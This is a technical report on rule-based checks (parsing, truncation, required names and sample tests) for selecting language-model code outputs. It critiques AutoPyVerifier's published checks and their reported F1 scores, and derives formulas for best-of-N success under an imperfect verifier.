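# Rule-based checks for selecting language model outputs: which flawed code they accept and how to validate them

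## What rule-based checks are and how their errors are counted

A rule-based check is a short program that accepts or rejects a language model's output according to fixed rules. For code, the usual rules are that the output parses, is not cut off partway, defines the function the task asks for, and gives the right answers on the few examples that come with the task. These checks do not use a second model, so most of them take very little compute, and anyone can read exactly what they test. They are also weak, because a program can satisfy all of these rules and still be wrong.

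### Why a system needs something to choose

A language model writes text piece by piece, with some randomness at each step, so a hundred requests for the same program can produce a hundred different attempts. Each attempt is a *candidate*, and the model that writes it is the *generator*. Drawing many candidates helps on hard tasks, because a generator that succeeds one time in fifty will probably succeed at least once in a few hundred tries. It also requires a way to pick out a correct candidate from the rest.

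Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, could sample millions of programs for one contest problem but submit only ten, a limit they adopted from programming contests. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, had up to 5,000 candidates for each part of a problem and could make 50 submissions per problem. Random selection from those candidates scored 300 points out of 600, while their selection method scored 447 with the same candidates.

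*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found an even wider gap in stored answers by a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to 128 mathematics problems. At least one of the many answers was correct for 98% of the problems, but submitting the most common answer to each problem got only about 43% right.

A *verifier* is anything that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate, such as a test suite, a second language model acting as judge, a neural network trained to score answers, or a rule-based check. *Best-of-N* means sampling N candidates and submitting the one the verifier prefers. Rule-based checks usually just accept or reject, so they can filter candidates but cannot rank the ones they accept.

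### Gate, filter, stopping rule

A check used as a *gate* decides whether a single output reaches the user, with no other candidate to fall back on if it rejects that output. Such a gate can't increase the number of correct answers that get through, so it helps only by blocking wrong ones. Iyengar measured the loss of correct answers on SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real software issues, but used a language model as the verifier instead of a set of rules. With one attempted repair per issue, discarding repairs that scored below 0.5 reduced the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%. Whether the gate is still worthwhile depends on how much damage a wrong repair does, which these figures don't measure.

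A check used as a *filter before ranking* removes candidates so that a slower or more sophisticated method can order the rest. AlphaCode kept only the programs that passed the examples in the problem statement, which removed about 99% of them, then grouped the survivors by behaviour and submitted one from each group. Samadi and colleagues first dropped every output that contained no recognisable code or did not compile. Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026) call this arrangement "staged verification" in *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* and use a learned scorer to rank the candidates that pass the filter. Mistakes matter less here because discarding a correct candidate does little harm if another correct one survives, and a wrong candidate that passes may still lose in the ranking.

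When a check is used as a *stopping rule*, the system draws candidates one at a time and submits the first that passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies this loop. In Iyengar's simulations on contest problems, stopping at the first acceptance succeeded nearly as often as a fixed plan while spending 5 to 25% less. But because the search ends there, no later candidate can replace one that was wrongly accepted, and each further draw gives a flawed check another chance to accept a wrong one.

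*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) shows that accepting wrong answers can do much more harm than rejecting correct ones when a verifier decides which tasks are finished. Bae let many tasks share one budget of attempts, removed each task once the verifier accepted an answer, and used past results to choose which task to attempt next. The gain from this planning persisted when the verifier rejected 20% of correct answers but almost vanished when it accepted 5% of wrong ones.

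The same checks also have other uses. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026), which has a language model write small sets of Python checks, lists feedback for repairing an answer and reward signals for training among their uses.

### Four families of check

*Parsing.* A parser turns source code into a syntax tree, whose nodes represent the program's functions, loops and expressions. If the code breaks the language's grammar, the parser reports an error and the check rejects the candidate. The check never runs the code, and it accepts a grammatically correct program even if the algorithm is wrong.

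A check can also look for signs of truncated text without running the code. Generators have a maximum output length, and an answer that reaches it stops there, typically leaving an unclosed bracket, a code block without its end marker, or a last line that ends in an operator. This check and parsing catch many of the same programs. Orlanski and colleagues left programs with syntax errors out of their training data because the length limit, rather than poor code, might have caused the errors. Their counts are consistent with this explanation. With one mid-sized generator on contest problems, the candidates that the syntax filter removed averaged about 1,220 tokens (word pieces), against about 910 for those that failed one of ten tests. Parsing misses the truncation if the cut falls between two finished statements, because the remaining code is valid but incomplete.

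*Matching required names.* Many tests call a function by name. Orlanski and colleagues note that the tests in HumanEval and MBPP, two widely used collections of short Python tasks, do so. A candidate that defines `isSquare` when the tests call `is_square` fails all of them, even if its body is correct. A name check searches the text or the syntax tree for the required definition, also without running the code. Contest problems often require no name, because the program reads input and prints output. The check then has nothing to compare, and its programmer must decide what it returns. A check that returns "accept" when the information it needs is missing *passes by default*.

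*Sample tests* run the candidate on the task's example inputs and compare the results with the expected outputs. This is the only one of the four families that runs the code, so it needs a time limit and an isolated environment in case the program loops forever or deletes files. Parsing, truncation and name checks are *surface checks*, which inspect the code's text or syntax but don't test its behaviour.

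Orlanski and colleagues show a failed program that illustrates the difference. The task is to decide whether a string consists of some piece written exactly twice in a row, as in "abcabc". The program instead checks whether repeating a piece any number of times rebuilds the string. It is tidy, complete and grammatical, so it would pass any surface check, but it prints YES for "aaa" instead of NO. The task's examples include "aaa", so running the program on them exposes the mistake.

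### Sample tests, hidden tests and reference labels

*Sample tests*, sometimes called public tests or example tests, are the few input-output pairs that come with a task. *Hidden tests* are a larger set withheld from the generator and used to judge correctness. In the test portion of Li and colleagues' CodeContests dataset, a problem has on average 1.7 sample tests, 9.4 hidden tests from the original contest, and 192.7 more that the researchers generated by altering existing inputs.

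Many incorrect programs can pass a check with fewer than two examples. Even HumanEval's own test suite, which is larger, accepts some flawed programs. Stroebl and colleagues describe a task that asks for the positive numbers in a list. One model's program picked the right numbers but converted each to an integer, so it would return 2.5 as 2. The program passed the original tests, which contained only integers, but failed an extended suite that included decimals.

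Scoring a check requires knowing which candidates are actually correct. This judgement, called the *reference label*, comes from hidden tests or from people. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) takes it from trusted tests or the verdicts of online judging platforms. *AetherCode* (2025) collected more than 30,000 correct and incorrect human solutions and recruited 67 contest programmers to write tests that the incorrect ones would fail, until the final test suites classified every solution in the collection correctly.

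Most reference labels are not that reliable. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, solutions labeled correct fail the problem's own tests. Some of those problems allow several correct outputs but have tests that accept only one, and some generated test inputs violate the problem's stated conditions. When a check accepts a correct program that such tests reject, the acceptance is wrongly counted as an error.

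### Four numbers from one table

Suppose a generator produces 100 candidates, of which 20 are correct and 80 are wrong according to the reference labels. A check accepts 19 of the correct candidates and 40 of the wrong ones.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 19 | 40 | 59 |
| Rejected | 1 | 40 | 41 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

*Precision* is the share of accepted candidates that are correct (19 of 59, or 32%). *Recall* is the share of correct candidates that the check accepts (19 of 20, or 95%). The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong candidates that the check accepts (40 of 80, or 50%). The *wrong share among accepted* is one minus precision (40 of 59, or 68%).

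*AetherCode* calls recall the "true positive rate", and Stroebl and colleagues call it "completeness" in their appendix. The share of wrong programs that the tests reject is one minus the false acceptance rate. *AetherCode* calls this share the "true negative rate", and Stroebl and colleagues call it "soundness".

Unlike recall and the false acceptance rate, precision depends on the share of candidates that are correct. If the same check kept its 95% recall and 50% false acceptance rate on a harder task, where only 20 of 1,000 candidates are correct, it would accept 19 correct programs and 490 wrong ones. Its precision would drop from 32% to under 4%. A precision figure is therefore of little use without the share of correct candidates.

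Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading here because it can rank a useless check above a useful one. The check in the table gets 59 of 100 verdicts right: 19 acceptances and 40 rejections. A check that rejects everything gets 80 right, but a system using it could never submit an answer. The accuracy of such a check rises with the share of wrong candidates, and on hard tasks nearly all candidates are wrong. In experiments by Orlanski and colleagues, ten tests removed between 90% and 97% of the candidates for CodeContests problems.

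To guard against such empty checks, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka score a set of checks by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is zero for a check that rejects everything. They also give a bonus to sets that accept more than half of the correct outputs and reject more than half of the wrong ones. The check in the table would miss that bonus because it rejects exactly half of the wrong candidates.

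Rule-based checks can have low recall, so false rejections need to be counted as well as false acceptances. *Veritas* (2026) compares verifiers that AI agents wrote for 33 command-line tasks with the official tests. Depending on the agent, the generated verifiers accepted only 30 to 52% of the candidates that the official tests accept. They did better on submissions that did nothing, rejecting 64 to 100% of them.

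### Two quantities under the name "false positive rate"

A false positive is a wrong candidate that the check accepts; the table has 40 of them. Researchers agree on this definition but divide the count by different totals. Iyengar divides by all wrong candidates, which would give 50% here. Li and colleagues examined by hand programs that had passed all tests and reported the share that were wrong (30% for HumanEval) as the "false positive rate". That method would give 68% here. From now on, "false acceptance rate" means only Iyengar's measure and "wrong share among accepted" only Li and colleagues' measure, whatever terms the original papers use.

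The two error rates can move in opposite directions. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the false acceptance rate rises with the strength of the generator, from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues. But Stroebl and colleagues measure how many of the programs that pass the tests are wrong, and they report that weaker models produce more false positives.

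Both findings can be true, because a strong generator's wrong programs can pass the tests more often even though a smaller share of its accepted programs are wrong. For example, if a strong generator writes 90 correct programs in 100, and the tests accept every correct program and 31% of the wrong ones, about 3 wrong programs get through, or about 3% of all accepted programs. If a weak generator writes 10 correct programs in 100, and the tests accept every correct program and only 1.5% of the wrong ones, one or two wrong programs get through. These make up about 12% of the accepted programs because the generator writes so few correct ones.

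Readers sometimes have to work out which error rate is being reported. Orlanski and colleagues report an "FPR" of 60.1% after ten tests for one of their smaller generators, without defining the term there. It can hardly be the false acceptance rate, because if ten tests remove at least 90% of all candidates, they cannot be accepting 60% of the wrong ones. The number makes sense as the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which means that most of the programs that passed ten tests were still wrong.

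## A published set of checks, read line by line

Reading a check's code shows why it goes wrong, which its error rate doesn't. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's system, AutoPyVerifier, has a language model revise a set of checks against labelled outputs. Their paper prints the initial and final sets for four benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. The checks for LiveCodeBench cover parsing, truncation, required names and sample tests, and also include rules against slow loops and hesitant comments.

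### How the search produces a set

GPT-4.1 wrote programs for 182 LiveCodeBench problems, and the benchmark's evaluator labelled each program correct or wrong. Another model then received a task description and labelled examples, and wrote up to three sets of checks. Each check is a function that returns true or false. Each set also includes a function that combines the results into a verdict, and the template for that function requires every check to return true.

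The search keeps all the sets it has produced and decides at each step which one to improve next. It picks the set with the highest value of

F1 + α · √(log(1 + T) / (1 + t)) − β · (number of checks) + γ · (1 if feasible, otherwise 0)

Here T is the number of times the search has picked any set, and t is the number of times it has picked this one. The square root is larger for sets picked less often. When T is 20, it is about 1.74 for a set never picked and 0.87 for one picked three times. "Feasible" sets, which get more than half of each kind of output right, receive the bonus already described. (The package that Pezeshkpour and Hruschka released instead describes this condition as a threshold on the precision of acceptances and of rejections.) The weights α, β and γ are each 0.1, 0.5 or 1. If F1 runs from 0 to 1, two extra checks at β = 0.5 subtract as much as the whole range of F1, so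 the formula can strongly favour small sets. Every final set has one to six checks.

To improve a set, the system calls the model twice, first as a *critic* and then as a *modifier*. The critic receives the code, the error statistics, ten random wrong outputs that the set accepted, and ten random correct outputs that it rejected. It describes the loopholes, the excessive restrictions and the missing checks. The modifier uses that diagnosis to write up to three revised sets. After 20 of these steps, the system returns the set with the highest F1, or the smaller set if two are tied.

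The checks must follow a contract that lets them import a few standard modules, such as `re` for text patterns and `ast` for parsing. They may not open files, start other processes or use `exec`, `eval` or `compile`, Python's functions for turning text into running code, so no check can run the candidate. When a check needs information that it can't compute easily, it names a *context field*, and a language model fills it in after reading the task and the output. The model is supposed to leave the field empty if it can't extract a value reliably.

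### A wrong program to try the checks on

Suppose a task asks for the largest sum of any non-empty run of neighbouring numbers in a list. For [1, -2, 3] the answer is 3. A generator writes this:

```python
class Solution:
    def maxSubArray(self, nums):
        best = 0
        current = 0
        for x in nums:
            current = max(0, current + x)
            best = max(best, current)
        return best
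```

The program goes through the list once and keeps the best sum it has seen. It wrongly starts `best` at 0, which is the sum of an empty run, and the task doesn't allow empty runs. It also resets `current` to 0 whenever the running sum turns negative. The program still returns the right answer if the list contains a number that is zero or more. For [-3, -1], the right answer is -1, but the program returns 0.

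### Is there code, and is it whole?

For LiveCodeBench, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka print the sets of checks that GPT-5.4 wrote, which scored best on that benchmark. The presence check rejects an empty answer, an answer with fewer than two lines, and any answer that contains "your code here", "not implemented" or "placeholder". It also counts lines with a Python keyword or a symbol such as `=` or `(`. Nearly every real program passes, including the one above, but a correct program fails if it has a variable named `placeholder`.

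The parsing check in the final set first reads a context field named `python_ast_parse_ok`. If the field holds true or false, that value is the verdict. The check examines the text itself only if the field holds neither value. According to the paper, a language model fills in these fields, so the check relies on a model's output where a parser would give an exact answer almost instantly. The contract permits the `ast` module, which contains a parser.

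An actual parser would still accept a lot of broken code, including the subarray program. The documentation of Python's *ast* module warns that code can parse and still fail to compile. Its example is `return 42`, which produces a valid syntax tree although a return statement has to be inside a function. The parser also accepts a misspelled variable, because the error appears only when the program runs.

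For truncation, both sets examine the last line. A line that ends in `=`, a comma, an opening parenthesis or an arithmetic operator counts as unfinished. So does a line that contains `if`, `for`, `else` or a similar keyword with no colon after it. That pattern catches a fragment such as `for x in`, but it also matches

`print("YES" if ok else "NO")`

which is a perfectly ordinary way to end a contest program. The initial set applies the pattern to every candidate, so it rejects correct programs that end like this. The final set applies it only when the parse field is empty.

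The initial set also counts the opening and closing brackets of all three kinds and rejects the program if the two totals differ. This catches a program that stops in the middle of a function call. But the check also counts brackets inside strings, so it can reject a correct program that measures nesting depth with a line such as `depth += 1 if c == "(" else -1`, which has one extra opening bracket. It accepts mismatched brackets such as `(]` because the totals agree.

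None of these rules catches code that was cut off between two complete statements. For example, an output limit might remove the last line of the subarray program, so that the code ends with `best = max(best, current)`. The code still parses, its brackets balance, and its last line looks finished, but the function no longer returns its result, so every call gives `None`, Python's empty value.

### Better evidence of truncation

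The service that runs a model usually reports why the model stopped writing, and that report doesn't depend on where the text ends. In OpenAI's *Chat* reference, the field is `finish_reason`, and its value is `length` when the output reached the maximum number of tokens set in the request. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists `max_tokens` for the same event and `model_context_window_exceeded` for a response that filled the model's context window, the total amount of text it can handle at once. Either interface would flag the subarray program that is missing its last line, which every text rule above accepts, and neither would flag a complete program merely because it ends with a conditional `print`.

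The stop reason does not always show whether the code is complete. OpenAI uses the value `stop` both for a natural ending and for a *stop sequence*, a string chosen by the developer at which generation ends. If that string occurs inside a program, the code breaks off there and the value is still `stop`. Anthropic reports stop sequences under their own value, but warns that a response marked `end_turn`, its value for a natural ending, is sometimes empty, so a presence check is still useful. A model may also finish its program and then hit the limit in the middle of an explanation, which leaves complete code in an incomplete response.

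To use this evidence, a system has to save the stop reason with the candidate. The prompt that fills in AutoPyVerifier's context fields contains the task, the output, the field names and descriptions of the checks, but no stop reason, so the printed checks can only look for signs in the text.

### Required names

Some LiveCodeBench problems require a class named `Solution` with a particular method. For these, the check in the final set searches the text for `class Solution` and for `def` followed by the method's name and an opening parenthesis. The subarray program has both.

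The check searches the program's text instead of its syntax tree, so it accepts `def maxSubArray(` anywhere, including in a comment or outside the class, where the tests won't call it. The search for the class also ignores case, but Python is case-sensitive, so a program that defines `class solution` passes the check and then fails every test that calls `Solution`.

The check can also reject a correct program, because a Python function can get a name by assignment. For example, a class could define a working method `largest_sum` and then add the line `maxSubArray = largest_sum`. Tests that call `maxSubArray` would run normally, but the check would reject the program because its pattern requires the word `def` before that name.

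The check takes the method's name from a context field. If the model leaves that field empty, the check skips the search for the method, and a program with the wrong method name passes. For problems that require reading input and printing output, the check looks for signs of input, signs of output, or a function named `solve` or `main`. These are weak evidence that the program reads the right input or prints the right answer.

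### Slow loops

Contest problems set time limits, and a program that compares every pair of elements will be too slow on a list of 100,000. The initial set has a filter for such programs. Its first step classifies a problem as large if the text contains a number of at least 100,000 or a power of ten from 10^5 upward. This rule doesn't distinguish the length of the list from the size of the numbers in it, so a problem with at most 100 elements counts as large if each element may be as big as 10^9.

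On a "large" problem, the filter rejects any program in which "for " occurs three or more times, including in comments such as "check for duplicates". It also rejects any program in which a loop over `range(n)` appears anywhere before another loop over a range. The pattern ignores indentation, so it treats consecutive loops as nested. Two consecutive passes over a list take time proportional to its length and are usually fast enough.

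A slow program can pass the filter with a small change of style. The pattern matches only if the first loop runs over `range(n)`, `range(m)` or `range(q)`, so a program passes if both loops run over `range(len(nums))`.

Another rule in the filter rejects any program that contains `for last_diff in dp[j]`. This looks like a line from one particular program, presumably a failed one among the labelled examples, so the rule is unlikely to help with any other problem. It also comes close to hard-coding labels from the development data, which the contract forbids.

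### Sample tests that pass by default

The final set includes a check on test results. It reads a field named `can_execute`, then looks for results from a "tiny oracle", a term the paper doesn't explain but which probably means a simple trusted solver for very small inputs. If it finds any, it ignores the sample tests and accepts the program only if all the tiny oracle tests passed. If it finds none, it applies the same rule to the sample tests. If there are no results of either kind, it returns true, so the program passes by default.

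Missing results are probably not rare. The contract forbids running the candidate, and the model that fills in the fields receives only text, with no report of an actual run. When asked how many sample tests passed, the model can leave the field empty, as its instructions require for anything it can't extract reliably. The check then accepts the flawed subarray program, the truncated version and a correct solution alike. Or the model can estimate the number by working through the code, but then the check depends on a language model's judgement, even though it looks like a test count.

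With a real test runner, the check would reject the truncated subarray program on any example, because `None` never equals the expected sum. The version that starts `best` at 0 would still pass [1, -2, 3] and would fail only on an example with all negative numbers. The controlled comparisons later in this report address how much syntax filters and test filters each contribute in practice.

Returning false when results are missing would not fix the problem, because the set would then reject every correct program on a task without examples. In the same paper, the set for AIME, a mathematics contest, includes a similar check that returns false whenever the reference answer is missing. A third value, "not tested", would avoid both errors and let a developer count how often the check lacked the data it needed.

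### Hesitant comments and the final verdict

The last check in the set searches for phrases that suggest the generator was unsure, such as "probably", "maybe", "let's try", "that's complicated" and "but that's too slow". These phrases could well be more common in wrong programs, because a model that can't solve a problem may reason in its comments, abandon one approach and submit whatever code it has written.

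Still, a comment doesn't affect what a program does. A correct solution with the comment `# maybe empty` fails the check but passes once the comment is deleted. The check converts the whole text to lower case before searching it, so it also rejects a correct program whose expected output includes "Maybe". The subarray program has no comments and passes.

It is unclear whether a failed sample test or a hesitant comment is enough to reject a program. The printed accept rule requires code to be present, to parse and to include the required names, but the listing breaks off after that. The package that Pezeshkpour and Hruschka released contains a toy example but not the LiveCodeBench sets.

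### The reported scores

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka report that when GPT-5.4 wrote the checks, F1 on LiveCodeBench rose from 47.4 for the initial set to 79.6 for the final one. The same sets, unchanged, scored 43.9 and 78.7 on programs by a different generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the checks, F1 was 37.8 both before and after the search.

Under the usual definition of F1, a check that rejects everything scores zero, so 37.8 would be a weak but real result. The table probably uses another version, such as the average of two F1 scores, one for finding correct outputs and one for finding wrong outputs. A check that rejects everything then scores above zero, because it gets credit for finding all the wrong outputs.

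Pezeshkpour and Hruschka don't say which version they used, so what follows is an inference from their published figures. In a separate experiment, they report that 71 of GPT-4.1's 182 LiveCodeBench programs were correct (39.0%). If the labelled programs had the same accuracy, 61.0% were wrong. Rejecting every program would then catch all the wrong ones with 61.0% precision, giving an F1 of 75.8 for the wrong class and zero for the correct class. The average of the two is 37.9, very close to the 37.8 in the table.

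Rejecting every output scores w / (1 + w), where w is the share of wrong outputs, and accepting every output scores c / (1 + c), where c is the share of correct ones. The other three benchmarks, which cover mathematics (AIME), function calls (ComplexFuncBench) and following instructions (IFBench), show the same kind of match.

| Benchmark | Outputs | Correct | Rejecting everything | Accepting everything | Matching scores in the table |
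|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 60 | 36.7% | 38.8 | 26.8 | 38.8 for three initial sets |
| LiveCodeBench | 182 | 39.0% | 37.9 | 28.1 | 37.8 for two initial sets and one final set |
| ComplexFuncBench | 240 | 61.7% | 27.7 | 38.1 | 27.7 for two initial sets |
| IFBench | 300 | 34.7% | 39.5 | 25.7 | 39.5 for one initial and one final set, 25.7 for one initial set |

Eleven of the 40 scores on GPT-4.1's outputs match in this way, and on AIME three different models produced initial sets with exactly the same score, so the matches are probably not coincidences. The most likely explanation is that these sets give every output the same verdict and therefore can't distinguish good outputs from bad ones. This can happen, for example, if one check always returns false because the field it needs is always empty.

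GPT-5.4 mini's score on IFBench rose from 25.7 to 39.5, which the paper lists as an improvement of 13.8 points. Accepting every output would score 25.7 and rejecting every output would score 39.5, so the search may only have replaced one useless set of checks with another. The scores on Flash-Lite's outputs support this reading. If Flash-Lite answered 29% of the IFBench tasks correctly, accepting everything would score 22.5 and rejecting everything 41.5, which nearly matches the two sets' actual scores of 22.4 and 41.5.

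The largest gain in the paper is 55.0 points, for GPT-5.4 on ComplexFuncBench. The score rises from 30.1, only 2.4 points above the score for rejecting everything, to 85.1. The final set of checks clearly separates GPT-4.1's correct outputs from the wrong ones, but on Flash-Lite's outputs it scored 49.7, as did five of the other nine entries for that benchmark. Rejecting everything would give 49.7 if only about 1% of Flash-Lite's outputs were correct. The transfer test on this benchmark would then include roughly three correct outputs out of 240, too few to show much.

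### What a score of 79.6 can mean

GPT-5.4's final set of checks for LiveCodeBench scores far above rejecting everything, on both generators. But the average F1 doesn't determine the set's precision or recall. A set that accepted all 71 correct programs and 37 of the 111 wrong ones would score about 80, with a precision of 66%. So would a set that accepted 40 of the correct programs and no wrong ones, with a precision of 100% and a recall of 56%. Someone who wants a stopping rule would much prefer the second set, though someone who wants a filter before ranking might prefer the first because it keeps every correct program.

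These checks also score surprisingly well, given that none of the text rules could tell the flawed subarray program from a correct one. One explanation is that GPT-4.1's failures on hard problems often leave visible traces, such as unfinished code or comments about giving up. The other is that the high score comes mostly from the context fields. If GPT-5.4 reads a program and estimates how many tests it passes, the set includes an estimate from a considerably stronger model than the one that wrote the program. The set would then cost as much as a language-model judge and share its errors, even though the Python code around it is deterministic. Scoring the set again with the test fields left empty would distinguish between the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report such a run.

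One check in the final AIME set compares the output's final answer with a field named `reference_answer`. If that field holds the official solution, the check is a grader and can't be used on problems whose answers are still unknown. But the prompt for filling in fields contains no official solution, so the model may have worked out the answer itself. The set's score of 80.1 suggests that the field was often empty or wrong, because the AIME labels record whether the final answer is correct, and a comparison with the right answer should agree with them almost perfectly. The set's other checks, which reject answers with several conflicting results or too many uses of the word "try", may also have removed some correct outputs.

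### Chosen and scored on the same outputs

Each search can produce up to 63 sets of checks, three at the start and three in each of 20 steps. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka repeated the search for all 27 combinations of α, β and γ and reported the best run. This gives up to about 1,700 sets for each model and benchmark, all scored on the same outputs used to calculate the final figure. AIME had only 60 such outputs. The best of so many sets will tend to score higher on these outputs than on new data, even if the search works well.

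The test on Flash-Lite's programs partly addresses this objection. GPT-5.4's LiveCodeBench set lost less than one point there, so it can't have fitted only the quirks of GPT-4.1's code. But the test used the same problems, and a rule such as the one about `last_diff` could suit a particular problem no matter which generator answered it. Ruling that out requires setting whole problems aside before the search begins, as the later section on validation explains.

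The paper also examines which kinds of check survive the search. GPT-5.4 sorted every function into one of seven categories, and a manual inspection found about 90% of its choices correct. Checks for required content became less common, while checks for consistency within an answer and checks that approximate correctness became more common. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka see a move towards more meaningful checks. The printed LiveCodeBench sets partly fit that description, since the final one includes a check on test results, but format checks were the largest category at the start and grew further. The categories describe what a function is supposed to examine, not how often it changes a verdict, so a sample-test check that always passes by default counts as much as one that rejects half the candidates.

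Finally, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka gave the best sets of checks to GPT-4.1 as tools it could call on a draft before answering. Its accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose from 39.0% to 42.9%, or from 71 solved problems to 78. The gain was larger on IFBench, from 34.7% to 51.7%. Many of IFBench's rules concern things a program can count, such as words or paragraphs. The new prompt also told the model to call at least one tool on its full draft and to revise if a check flagged a problem, so some of the gain may come from looking at the draft again. A run with the same request for revision but no checks would show how much. It could change the conclusion on LiveCodeBench, where the gain was seven problems.

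## What an imperfect check does to selection, worked out in formulas

The usefulness of a set of checks depends on the checks' own errors, how often the generator succeeds, and how many candidates the generator writes. Iyengar combines these in one formula for the chance of submitting a correct answer.

### The success formula

Take a single task. Let p be the chance that a candidate is correct, t the check's recall and f its false acceptance rate. With probability tp, a new candidate is correct and the check accepts it. With probability f(1 − p), it is wrong and the check accepts it anyway. The sum is the chance that the check accepts a candidate at all:

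s = tp + f(1 − p)

The system draws N candidates and submits one at random from those that the check accepted. If the check rejected all of them, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure. The chance of success is

(tp / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The left-hand factor is the check's precision on this task, which is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. The right-hand factor is the chance that the check accepts at least one candidate. The check rejects a single candidate with probability 1 − s, so it rejects all N with probability (1 − s)^N.

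Picking an accepted candidate at random is equivalent to putting the candidates in random order and submitting the first one the check accepts. The chance that candidate k is the first one accepted and is also correct is (1 − s)^(k − 1) · tp, and summing this over k from 1 to N gives the formula's product of two factors. The formula therefore also applies when candidates are drawn one at a time until the check accepts one, up to a limit of N draws.

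The derivation assumes that candidates are independent once the task is fixed, so one rejection doesn't change the odds for the next candidate. This assumption fits separate samples from the same prompt well, but it doesn't fit a system that gives the generator its failed attempts to repair.

As N grows, (1 − s)^N shrinks to zero and success approaches tp/s. More candidates make it more likely that the check accepts something, but they don't change the share of acceptances that are correct. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expression from Bayes' rule and gives 1/s as the average number of draws until the first acceptance.

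### Four checks on one task

Suppose p is 0.2 and every check has perfect recall, so t is 1. The false acceptance rates below are illustrative, and a later section gives measured ones.

| Check | f | N = 1 | N = 3 | N = 10 | Limit | Average draws to first acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 0.97 | 20.0% | 20.5% | 20.5% | 20.5% | 1.0 |
| Sample tests | 0.50 | 20.0% | 31.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.7 |
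| Strong test suite | 0.02 | 20.0% | 48.0% | 84.5% | 92.6% | 4.6 |
| Perfect check | 0 | 20.0% | 48.8% | 89.3% | 100% | 5.0 |

With the parsing check, extra candidates add half a percentage point, no matter how many there are. The sample tests get close to their limit after three candidates, so further sampling adds little. Results with the strong suite keep improving for longer, and at N = 3 they are still almost as good as with a perfect check. Iyengar proves more generally that the loss from false acceptances is at most N times f. A fairly strict check therefore loses little when N is small but can lose more when N is large.

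Precision is easier to reason about as odds, meaning correct acceptances divided by wrong ones. These odds are

p / (1 − p) · t / f

so the check multiplies the generator's own odds by t/f. With perfect recall and p = 0.2, a precision of 90% requires a false acceptance rate of 2.8% or less. On a harder task where p is 0.02, it requires 0.23%. The tasks on which a system most needs many candidates are also the ones that demand the strictest check.

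The limit exceeds p only if t is larger than f, that is, if the check accepts correct candidates more often than wrong ones. The difference between the limit and p is p(1 − p)(t − f)/s, which *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) calls the "verifier gain". The term t − f is Youden's index, a standard measure of diagnostic tests. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this index also governs how far sampling with a flawed verifier falls short of the best achievable result.

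Lu and colleagues compared the predicted gain with the gain from real resampling for 144 pairs of language models, one writing answers and the other judging them. The prediction tracked the measured gain more closely with ten attempts than with three, as expected, since it is a limit approached as the number of attempts grows.

### The cost of low recall

With a single attempt, the formula reduces to tp, which does not depend on the false acceptance rate, and any recall below 1 lowers the number of tasks solved. This explains why the model-based verifier in the first section cut the share of resolved SWE-Bench issues from 32.5% to 25.1%. Its recall was about 77% (25.1/32.5), so it rejected nearly a quarter of the correct patches.

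Even the best of the three thresholds that Iyengar tried (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7) lowered performance by 1.8 points with one attempt (N = 1). Iyengar's planning method, which chooses a threshold for each number of attempts, used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

Low recall matters less as N grows, because a later correct candidate can replace a rejected one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a reward model for mathematics, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong answers were artificial corruptions, which may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes. With those rates and p = 0.2, the formula gives the reward model a success rate of 12.2% at N = 1, compared with 20.0% for the sample tests in the table. At N = 3 the reward model is slightly ahead, with 31.7% against 31.2%,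 and at N = 10 the rates are 68.3% and 33.3%.

When the check rejects every candidate, a system can still submit one of them. Lu and colleagues kept the last attempt in their resampling experiment. This adds (1 − s)^(N − 1) · (1 − t)p to the chance of success, which is the probability that the check rejects the first N − 1 candidates and the last is correct but wrongly rejected. At N = 1 the total chance of success is exactly p, so the fallback cancels the loss from wrong rejections. But the system then always submits something, so the check cannot serve as a gate against wrong code.

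### Joining checks

Most sets of checks accept a candidate only if every check accepts it. Medical statisticians have long studied the same rule for combining diagnostic tests, and *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) gives the formulas. If the checks make their errors independently, the recalls multiply, and so do the false acceptance rates. Five checks with 95% recall each would then have a joint recall of 77%. If their errors are related, the joint recall can be anywhere from 75%, when each check rejects different correct programs, to 95%, when they all reject the same ones. Joint recall can never be higher than the lowest recall in the set.

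Requiring programs to pass an additional check can't raise the false acceptance rate, but it lowers the rate only if the new check rejects wrong programs that the earlier ones accept. Suppose two checks each accept half of all wrong programs and every correct one, and 20% of programs are correct (p = 0.2). If the checks' errors are independent, together they accept a quarter of wrong programs, and adding the second check raises precision from 33.3% to 50%. If both accept the same wrong programs, the second check changes nothing. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) stress in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* that studies of each test in isolation don't reveal this overlap, so multiplying published error rates relies on a strong assumption of independence.

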